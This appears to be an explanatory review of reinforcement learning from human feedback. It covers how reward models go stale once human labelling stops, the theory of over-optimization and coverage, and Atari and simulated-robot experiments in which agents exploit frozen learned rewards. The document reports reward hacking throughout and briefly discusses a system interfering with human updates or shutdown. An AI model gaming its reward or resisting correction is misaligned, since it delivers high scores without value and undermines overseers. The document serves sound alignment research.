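# What goes wrong when optimization continues after human feedback collection has stopped

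## How learned rewards are trained, and what stops when labelling stops

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games, and companies now use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which sample they will prefer. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to get higher scores from the reward model. Human judgement enters through the comparisons, and training can continue long after people stop making them.

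In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for that number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A person could judge each attempt, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost too much. A second model, called the reward model, therefore scores the attempts that no person sees.

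### From a starting model to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template for language models. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, starting from GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples on some 13,000 prompts. The result was the starting policy. A "policy" is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

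Next, models produced several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and contractors labelled them by ranking between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each pair gives one label, which records which of the two responses a person thought was better. These labels are relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that every response may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is merely less wrong.

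The researchers built the reward model from a copy of a model that had learned from the demonstrations. They removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and a response. In the last stage, they used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifted the policy's probabilities towards higher-scoring responses. The reward model did not change during this stage. A reward model that stays fixed while a policy trains against it is called a frozen reward model.

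Training recipes have since grown much longer. Lambert's *Training Overview* describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, some of which need no learned reward because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right. Reward models are still used where quality is a matter of judgement. The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined reward models with automatic checks.

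### Turning comparisons into scores

People disagree about which response is better. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another a little under three-quarters of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a probability of preference, usually with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

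$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. It predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives their odds of winning.

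Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores response A 1 point above response B, which implies a probability of about 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. If the labeller chose A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.27, about 1.31, and fitting moves the scores closer together or reverses their order.

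Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 points to every score would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand, setting the average score of the contractors' demonstrations to 0. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores, not as an absolute grade. The fitted model also returns a score for any text, but the labels constrain that score only when the text resembles labelled responses. Otherwise the score is an extrapolation, and nothing in the output marks it as one.

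### The penalty for moving away

If the training algorithm pursued the score alone, the policy could end up a long way from ordinary language. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, mention a reward for safety: a policy that maximizes it tends to refuse every request. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a reference policy, normally the starting one. The quantity to maximize becomes

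$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference's. For a single response, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The divergence is the average log ratio over the responses the policy produces, measured in nats. If the reference would write a response once in 1,000 tries and the policy writes it once in 100, its log ratio is 2.3 nats. With β set to 0.1, the penalty takes 0.23 points off that response's score. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves it less room to increase its reward.

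*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) gives several purposes for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses. In the paper's work on writing style, it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. It also stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, the purpose that matters most once labelling has ended.

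The penalty protects against reward model errors less than it may seem to. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the exact policy that maximizes the penalized objective. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and people would find them equally good, but the reward model wrongly scores one of them a point higher. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy produces the overrated response about 7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. Actual training runs only approximate this optimum, and a run that ends early may stay well short of it. But optimization still amplifies whatever errors the scores contain,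 and the penalty controls how much without providing any information about which scores are wrong.

### What "online" can mean

Papers on this subject divide methods into offline and online, which causes a lot of confusion because they use "online" to refer to different processes. The original design of Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side: the policy produced new behaviour and trained on the predicted rewards, people compared clips of that behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. Any of these can stop while another continues, and "online" has been used for different ones.

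*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls a method online if the policy trains on fresh responses of its own. A model fitted to the same fixed set of labels that the offline method uses judges those responses, so no person judges anything new. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) also defines the term by where the responses come from, and allows the feedback to come from a reward model or an automatic checker. Within this usage, *BPO* (2024) calls training online if the samples come from any intermediate version of the policy, and on-policy only if they always come from the current one. According to Lambert, companies that buy labels use the terms more loosely and call data on-policy when it comes from the current family of models.

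Xiong and colleagues define offline learning as learning without further interaction with people, and online learning as learning that involves asking people questions during training. Chi and colleagues also define online RLHF by the collection of additional preference data. By this definition, the last stage of InstructGPT's training was offline, but it would be online by Tang and colleagues' definition.

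Developers usually refit the reward model when they collect new labels, since a label has no effect on the policy until some model has learned from it. But either can happen without the other. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) refits the reward model without new human labels, using the model's own scores to sort the policy's new responses into positive and negative examples and then training the model on the result. Lambert notes that some companies use their customers' choices between two responses only to evaluate models, so those labels don't lead to a refit.

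| Training set-up | Fresh responses | Fresh human labels | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues, last stage | yes | no | no |
| Tang and colleagues, "online" | yes | no | no |
| Tang and colleagues, "offline" | no | no | no |
| *The Flip Side of RLHF* | yes | no | yes |

When human feedback ends, only the middle column changes to "no". Fresh responses matter here because the reward model has to score each one, and as the policy changes, more of them are unlike anything in the labelled set. Offline preference learning, of which direct preference optimization is the best-known method, trains only on the labelled responses, so it never has a reward model score new ones. The resulting policy can still give high probability to responses outside that set.

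### Labels once, labels in rounds, and learning after release

The simplest arrangement is to collect labels once. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) explains that this is popular because RLHF would ideally have a person respond to everything the model writes, which is usually infeasible, so developers settle for a fixed dataset of prompts, responses and preferences. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states formally that when the log of comparisons is fixed, the fitted model has no influence on the data. If the reward model overrates some behaviour of the policy, no later comparison will expose the error.

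Collecting labels in rounds restores that influence. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the loop. The current policy writes a pair of answers to each new prompt, a judge picks the better one, the reward model trains on all the comparisons gathered so far, and the policy then trains against the updated reward model. A refresh consists of collecting new human labels on current behaviour and then refitting the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues observed that their procedure could be repeated this way, although most of their comparisons came from policies trained only on demonstrations.

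The reward model is frozen between refreshes, so working in rounds shortens the periods when the policy trains without new human feedback but does not eliminate them. Their length depends partly on logistics. In the contracts Lambert describes, vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, and buyers must book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. A developer who finds the policy changing faster than expected cannot always get new labels immediately.

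When training runs in rounds, the KL penalty can measure distance from different reference policies. Xiong and colleagues keep the original starting policy as the reference throughout, while some other methods reset it to the previous round's policy. With resetting, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but the steps add up, and over many rounds the estimated reward comes to dominate the final policy.

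The third arrangement is a continual-learning agent, a released product that keeps learning from use. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, a company post about its coding assistant, describes a process that turns customers' interactions with the assistant into a training signal and produces a new version every five hours. People are still involved, but they are using the assistant for their own work rather than carefully comparing pairs of responses. When they give a thumbs-down or abandon a suggestion, that is evidence about quality, but someone still has to decide how to convert it into reward. Whether human feedback has stopped in such a system depends on whether these reactions count as labels.

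### Two ways a learned reward goes stale

A reward model that predicted people's choices well when it was trained can later become inaccurate even though its weights haven't changed. One cause is policy drift, in which the policy moves away from the behaviour that people labelled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch a reward-model generalization gap, meaning the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training responses and on the optimized policy's responses. In its example, labellers may often have preferred longer answers because those answers contained more, and the reward model may have learned to reward length itself. The policy then pads its answers, which raises their scores without making them more useful.

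Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing what people wanted. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while quality by the true standard falls. More labels on the original responses may not prevent either. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two benefits of preference data. More data can improve the fit on the original responses, while data closer to what the policy now produces can reduce the mismatch between those responses and the policy's current ones.

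The other cause is target drift, in which the world or people's wishes change and the labels no longer match them. A label records what one person preferred, under one set of instructions, at one time. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Their instructions to labellers also changed, putting helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. That change was deliberate, but it shows how a label can stop matching what its collectors want even though the response it describes stays the same. Facts change too, and an answer about a law or a piece of software that deserved its high score one year may be wrong the next.

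A developer can stop policy drift by stopping training, or slow it with a stronger KL penalty. Neither step helps against target drift, which affects even a policy that no longer changes, and a strong penalty may tie the policy to outdated habits. Under policy drift, old labels remain accurate but describe responses the policy no longer writes, so it makes sense to keep them and add new ones, as *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* does with its growing dataset. Target drift makes some old labels false, and a reward model trained on all the labels learns a mixture of past and present preferences. Refitting the reward model without new labels could at best help with policy drift, because neither the old labels nor the policy's outputs contain evidence that people have changed their minds.

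## Theory: why a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and that more labels on the original responses will not fix this. Policy drift would be harmless if the reward model had learned exactly what people want, because it would then score new responses as well as old ones, however far the policy moved.

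### The best fit depends on the responses

The argument starts with how developers fit a reward model. As they collect more labels on the starting policy's responses, the fitted model approaches the best one in its model class for those responses. The model class is the set of all scoring rules that a model of that design can represent.

The second premise is that the policy changes during training, and each update depends on how the reward model ranks the policy's current responses. The most useful reward model at that point is the one that best predicts people's preferences between those responses.

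The third premise is that no model in the class matches the human standard exactly, so every model is wrong somewhere. Fitting can leave large errors mainly where labelled responses are rare. Once the policy starts writing those rare responses, the model that was best for the starting policy is generally no longer the best, and the updates computed from it generally point in the wrong direction. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses and unlimited training time.

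The proof establishes only that the old model predicts current preferences no better than the best model for them would. It does not establish how large the gap is, and a reward model can lose some accuracy while still ranking most responses correctly. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that correcting the reward model, which they do by reweighting the old labels towards current responses, would not necessarily lead training to an optimal policy.

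### An example with answer length

Suppose an answer's value depends only on its length. If x is the length in hundreds of words, the value is 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words and returns to zero at 400. The developer's reward model can only represent straight lines. The starting policy writes answers spread evenly between 0 and 200 words. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume people report each answer's value directly. The straight line that fits these values with the smallest squared error has a slope of +2. If the answers had been spread evenly between 200 and 400 words, the slope would have been −2.

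| Length in words | True value | Score, line fitted to 0–200 words | Score, line fitted to 200–400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 8.67 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 200 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| 300 | 3 | 6.67 | 2.67 |
| 400 | 0 | 8.67 | 0.67 |

Within the range that people judged, the first line is off by at most 0.67. A policy trained on it writes increasingly long answers, which get better until they reach 200 words. After that, the score keeps rising while the value falls, and at 400 words the answers are worthless. A million more labels on answers under 200 words would only confirm the slope of +2. Fitting to pairwise comparisons would change the slopes somewhat but not their signs.

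A KL penalty would stop the lengthening at some point, but not necessarily at the right length. Suppose the starting lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 30, and the fitted slope is again +2. The policy that maximizes the penalized score averages 200 words if β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.18, and 400 words if β is 0.06. Someone couldn't tell from the scores that the first setting is preferable, and would have to read the longer answers to judge.

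### If the model class contains the truth

The argument depends on the third premise, which Ackermann and colleagues state without proving. If the reward model in the example also had an x² term, it could represent the true value. Unlimited labels on answers under 200 words would then recover the whole curve, including the decline that no labeller saw. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) credits the classic analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira. He showed in 2000 that a change in the inputs calls for a correction when the model class excludes the truth, as when a straight line is used to approximate a quadratic. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the class contains the truth, ordinary fitting to the old data is enough for a large set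 of problems, and that no other method could achieve a better error rate.

Reward models are large neural networks, which are far more flexible than a straight line. Gogolashvili and colleagues observe that extra capacity brings a model closer to the favourable case, which is consistent with findings that very large models cope better with changed inputs. But a flexible class of models can still exclude the true function, for example if the class contains only smooth functions and the true one has jumps. For one flexible class, kernel ridge regression, they prove that ordinary fitting in that case produces an approximation that depends on where the data lie, as it does for straight lines.

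There is also reason to expect some mismatch at any size, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each response one score and so cannot represent a group of people who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. How much this matters for the responses a policy drifts towards is an empirical question.

When labels are limited, a flexible reward model can be much less accurate outside the labelled range than within it, even if it has the right form. Suppose each reported value in the length example contains random noise, and the developer fits a quadratic to many answers spread evenly between 0 and 200 words. The fitted curve's typical error at 400 words is then about 17 times its typical error within the labelled range, because small errors in the estimated curvature grow quickly outside the data.

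### Noise in rarely labelled responses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, attribute over-optimization to this kind of noise. In their example there are three possible responses, the first worth 1 and the other two worth 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the third response wins its one comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, it has never lost in the data, so the fit keeps improving as its score rises. Training to convergence therefore gives the third response an infinitely higher score than the first, and a policy trained on the scores always chooses it.

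The chance of such an accident rises with the number of rarely labelled responses. If labellers had compared each of ten worthless responses with the best one just once, the probability that at least one had won would be about 96%. Most of the scores might be reasonable, but optimization selects the highest, which is likely to be an overestimate.

More labels on the original responses would eventually remove this noise, because each rare response would be compared with the best one many times. They would not correct the straight line in the length example, where the error comes from the limits of the model class. If a developer doubles the labels and sees no improvement, that is some evidence that the model class is the problem.

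The example exaggerates the problem because it scores every response separately and fits the labels as closely as possible. In a neural network, training on one response also changes the scores of similar responses. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data, which keeps the scores of rare responses close to where they started. They also accept that bias, as well as noise, may contribute to over-optimization.

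### Coverage, and how much the error can grow

Whatever its cause, a reward model's error matters more as the policy leaves the labelled responses. Theorists measure this with coverage, the extent to which the labelled data include what the policy now writes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* proves a bound of the form

$$\text{error in the average score} \;\le\; C \times \text{typical error on labelled responses}$$

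The typical error is the root mean square of the difference between the reward model's score and the true reward. C measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the labelled ones, and it equals 1 if they have not moved. If the policy writes only responses of a kind that made up 1% of the labelled data, in the same proportions as before, C is 10. If they made up 0.01%, C is 100. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and a typical error of 0.05, the average score could be off by up to 0.5 in the first case. In the second case the bound is 5, which gives no information because it is wider than the scale.

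The paper shows that C is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for responses. A reward model can therefore become less reliable because users ask new kinds of questions, even if the policy answers the old ones as before. The bound assumes that everything the policy writes had some chance of appearing in the labelled data. It also depends on the typical error measured against the true reward, which developers usually cannot observe because people supply comparisons rather than true scores.

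Theorists express the resulting loss as regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best achievable policy. As Ackermann and colleagues summarize it, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under distribution shift a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret. For example, suppose a reward model is wrong about only one kind of response, which makes up one in every 10,000 labelled responses. People value it at 0, the reward model scores it at 1, and the best other response is worth 0.9. The typical error is 0.01, so the model would do extremely well on a test with labelled data. But the policy that maximizes its scores writes only the worthless response, and its regret is 0.9. C is 100 here, so the bound allows an error of 100 × 0.01 = 1, which matches the model's error on that response.

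So the bound cannot be tightened in general, and good accuracy on old data doesn't guarantee good accuracy after the policy changes. This result shows only what can happen, and doesn't give the probability that training will find such a response or that a real reward model contains one. People often quote Goodhart's law here, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but *From Approximation to Emergence* rightly cautions that it "is not a theorem about every reward model".

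### Why offline methods need broader coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to compare direct preference optimization (DPO), an offline method, with a method that is online in Tang and colleagues' sense. In the online method, the policy trains on its own new responses, which a frozen reward model scores. That reward model is fitted to the labels that DPO uses, so both methods learn from the same human judgements.

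DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, compared with the reference policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy produces A and B equally often but never C. The labels therefore compare only A with B, and DPO's measure of fit depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A policy that produces A 60% of the time and B 40% fits the labels exactly as well as one that produces A 6% of the time, B 4%, and C 90%.

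Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even under the stronger assumption that the scores implied by the DPO policy are close to the true values for A and B. The policy can still give some probability to C. Since the reference policy never writes C, the KL divergence from it is then infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective that DPO is supposed to maximize. Ruling this out requires a reference policy that gives a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might write. Song and colleagues call this condition global coverage.

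The online method computes its KL penalty on responses the current policy has just written, so any probability on C affects the penalty immediately. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed 2R/β. The reference then needs to cover only the policies within that distance, a weaker condition called local coverage. Under local coverage, regret is at most proportional to the typical error on labelled responses multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is never larger than the one for DPO and can be much smaller.

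The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for the reward model, and it concerns guarantees rather than average results. Real language models give every text some probability, so the penalty is very large rather than infinite. Neural networks also generalize between similar responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which shared features let DPO raise the probability of the best response even though that response never appeared in the data.

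### What a distance penalty can guarantee

Local coverage always holds formally, but the coverage factor can be enormous. Song and colleagues calculate that it can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, a policy that writes one particular response half the time may be nearly 500 million times as likely to write it as the reference policy was. KL divergence averages the logarithms of such ratios, so even a huge increase in one response's probability can produce only a moderate divergence. A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses would almost certainly never have seen that response.

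Whether this leads to failure depends partly on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose frequency falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency falls more slowly. For example, the reference policy might write a certain response once in a million tries, and the reward model might overrate it by 100,000 points. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 tries would gain about 100 points of average score, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.006 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, there are policies with arbitrarily high scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence that are no better than the reference policy by the true standard.

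By contrast, they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that value has no upper bound. They then examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. That makes the extreme failure unlikely for these models, though the search could have missed a better sequence.

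The independence assumption is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to be violated in practice. It fails in the length example, where longer answers have larger errors and, beyond 200 words, lower true value. The reward model in that example has no extreme errors, but optimization still makes the answers worse.

A different measure of distance gives a firmer guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reward that correlates with the true one on the base policy's behaviour. If the correlation is r, and gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

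$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the policy has moved, but unlike KL divergence it grows very quickly when a policy favours something the base policy rarely did. The coverage factor C equals the square root of 1 + χ². With a correlation of 0.8 and a score gain of 2, the true gain is at least 1 if χ² is 4. If χ² is 16, the lower limit is −0.5, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from.

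A developer could use this formula to decide when to stop, but would need to know r, which requires some access to the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. The bound can also be negative from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues show that it is hard in general to guarantee an improvement in true reward, so in some cases the only safe choice is to stay with the base policy.

### Objectives that leave something out

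*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a problem that would arise even without learning or noise. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

Their example is a content recommender. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers optimize only those. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The sum of revenue and engagement is then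 only 10 and can still rise, so optimization continues. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

For their general theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering any attribute always frees resources for others, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If an attribute left out of the objective can fall low enough, optimizing that fixed objective eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorem requires the objective to stay fixed and optimization to run to completion, whereas stopping at 20 in the example would have been fine.

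Unlike this objective, a learned reward model takes whole responses as input and doesn't require anyone to list in advance what matters. It might still miss an attribute that labellers never noticed or that hardly varied between the responses they compared. Including every attribute would not fully solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the theoretical model to agents whose objectives include all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimization can still end in catastrophe.

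Regular human updates change the result, even though the objective stays incomplete. In the interactive version of the model, a person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can choose an objective for which any improvement near the current state also increases what the person actually values. This objective should contain the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the recommendation example, those are revenue and engagement, which yield seven times as much value per unit of resources as diversity or well-being. At 5 each, all four yield the same value per unit, and the person should stop the system. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being would yield more, but an objective fixed at the start cannot reflect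 this change.

These updates help only under conditions that real systems may not meet. The person must be able to see the whole state and know which attributes currently matter most, and the system must not interfere with the updates. The system must also give up a neglected attribute only when doing so serves its objective. Otherwise it could destroy a great deal for a negligible gain before the next update, and the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. The world must also not change too much between updates. A faster optimizer can leave the region where the objective is reliable before the next update, so it may be unsafe on a schedule that was safe for a slower system.

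## Experiments in games and simulated control

In video games and simulated robotics, a program can compute how well a system is doing, which is rarely possible when quality depends on human judgement. Researchers hide this true reward from the agent (the policy that acts in the environment) and train the agent on a learned reward instead. In most of the experiments below, a simulated judge labels pairs of clips and usually or always picks the one with the higher true reward. Researchers can measure whether optimizing the learned reward raises or lowers the true reward.

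### Two designs and the case they leave out

Early-labels experiments and retraining experiments are easy to confuse. In an early-labels experiment, researchers collect all the labels at the start of training, fit a reward model to them, and continue training the same agent on that model. In a retraining experiment, they collect labels throughout one agent's training, then freeze the finished reward model and use it to train a new agent from scratch.

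Neither kind of experiment quite matches the situation of a developer who trains an agent with labels for a while and then continues without them. An early-labels experiment does train the same agent throughout, but its reward model is fitted only to incompetent behaviour. It can show that labels on old behaviour are not enough, but it probably exaggerates the harm for a developer who stops labelling later.

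A retraining experiment starts with a much better reward model than the original run did, but that model has to guide an untrained agent, possibly along a route that the first agent never took. If the new agent learns to exploit the reward model, then the model has a flaw that ordinary training can find, though the original agent might never have found it. A new agent can also fail because the reward model guides untrained agents badly, which wouldn't matter for an agent that is already competent.

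### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues normally collect labels throughout training, but they also tested a version of their method that collected them only early on. Each run used 700 simulated labels for robotics tasks and 5,500 for Atari games. The standard method used essentially the same number, so the main difference was when the labels were collected.

The agents trained with only early labels performed poorly, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to policy drift. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a tennis-like game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys.

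The early labels probably explain this. An untrained Pong agent loses almost every point, so clips of its play show many points lost and few won. A reward model fitted to those clips could learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. The resulting agent stopped improving, but it was still much better than an untrained one, because an endless volley scores 0 while an untrained agent loses by about 20 points.

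Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback generally has to continue during training. Their experiment supports this for agents that start with no skill. It is weaker evidence about language models, whose starting policies already write competent answers, so even the first labels cover behaviour fairly close to the final policy's.

Later labels may also reflect criteria that nobody thought of earlier. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators describe in their own words how one robot's attempt is better than another's. These descriptions may change as the policy becomes more capable. For example, while a robot keeps dropping a cup, annotators have little reason to mention how gently it puts the cup down.

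### New agents and finished reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known retraining experiment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, using expert demonstrations and 6,800 simulated labels, 500 collected at the start and the rest at a declining rate during training. Each label compared two 25-step clips, so the labelled clips made up at most 0.7% of the 50 million steps in a training run.

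For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it for another 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing labels in any game, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes in the learned reward, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed.

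A poor fit to the labels is an unlikely explanation. In most games, including Montezuma's Revenge, reward models fitted to simulated labels matched the true reward reasonably well on the behaviour of a successfully trained agent. The new agents apparently found other behaviour on which the two rewards differed, as theory allows.

Ibarz and colleagues had chosen the same three games because they are hard to explore. A new agent may wander for a long time before it finds real points, so it has more chances to come across an error in the learned reward first. The experiment did not test this explanation, and three games out of nine are too few to establish it.

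Ibarz and colleagues also saw agents exploit the reward model while labelling continued, but only temporarily. True scores fell while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Once the bad behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips sent for labelling, and the updated reward model stopped rewarding it. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when no new feedback was being collected.

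These temporary drops may be more relevant than the collapses to a developer who stops labelling, because they happened to the original agents. If labelling had ended during a drop, no later label would have corrected the reward. This is an inference, because Ibarz and colleagues did not stop labelling partway through a run and then follow the same agent.

### More training between labels

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for causes of failed retraining. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and penalized slightly for forceful movements. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of simulated labels at 2,000. With 50 rounds of labelling, the gap between rounds grew from about 20,000 steps to 160,000.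 For each setting they trained ten original agents, then trained five new agents on each of the ten frozen reward models.

The original agents did better with more training, but new agents trained with the resulting reward models did worse, and they did worst at the longest setting. A developer who evaluated only the original agents would have concluded that this setting was best.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mix of behaviour in the labelled clips. An agent that trains for longer between rounds learns to run well sooner, so more of the clips show good running. In an example run with 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread more evenly. A reward model fitted mostly to good running may distinguish fast from slightly faster but give little guidance on getting from flailing to running, which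 a new agent has to learn first.

This remains a hypothesis. McKinney and colleagues changed the amount of training, which also changed the mix of clips. A direct test would keep the amount of training fixed and add labels on poor behaviour. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of longer gaps between labels and more training overall, because the two increased together.

If the hypothesis is correct, the same labels could be good for the original agent and bad for a new one. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that labels should focus on what the current policy does. Methods that choose clips where reward models disagree can waste labels on situations the current agent rarely encounters. This advice suits an agent that gets regular labels during training. A reward model that will later train a beginner needs broader coverage. An agent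 that continues training without new labels falls between these cases, since it doesn't need to relearn the basics but may move beyond the behaviour that most of the labels covered.

A second experiment gave a different result. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns a reward for reaching one corner, more training between labels did not noticeably harm new agents, which did slightly better than the original ones. Yet the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, according to a standard measure of the distance between reward functions. A reward model can therefore get worse by this measure without affecting the behaviour it produces.

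McKinney and colleagues think the grid may be too simple for a gradual decline. An agent in the grid either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, in which case a new agent will match it, or explores too little and fails completely. The retraining method may also have mattered. New agents in HalfCheetah had to learn by trial and error, while in the grid the researchers calculated the new policy directly from the learned reward. A reward that guides untrained agents poorly would do less damage in that calculation, which takes every square into account at once.

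A third experiment points to a different kind of flaw. The grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and a single neural network sometimes gave places in it spuriously high scores. Some new agents did substantially better than the original ones, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the scores of five networks, the original agents' performance hardly changed, and every new agent did at least as well as its original.

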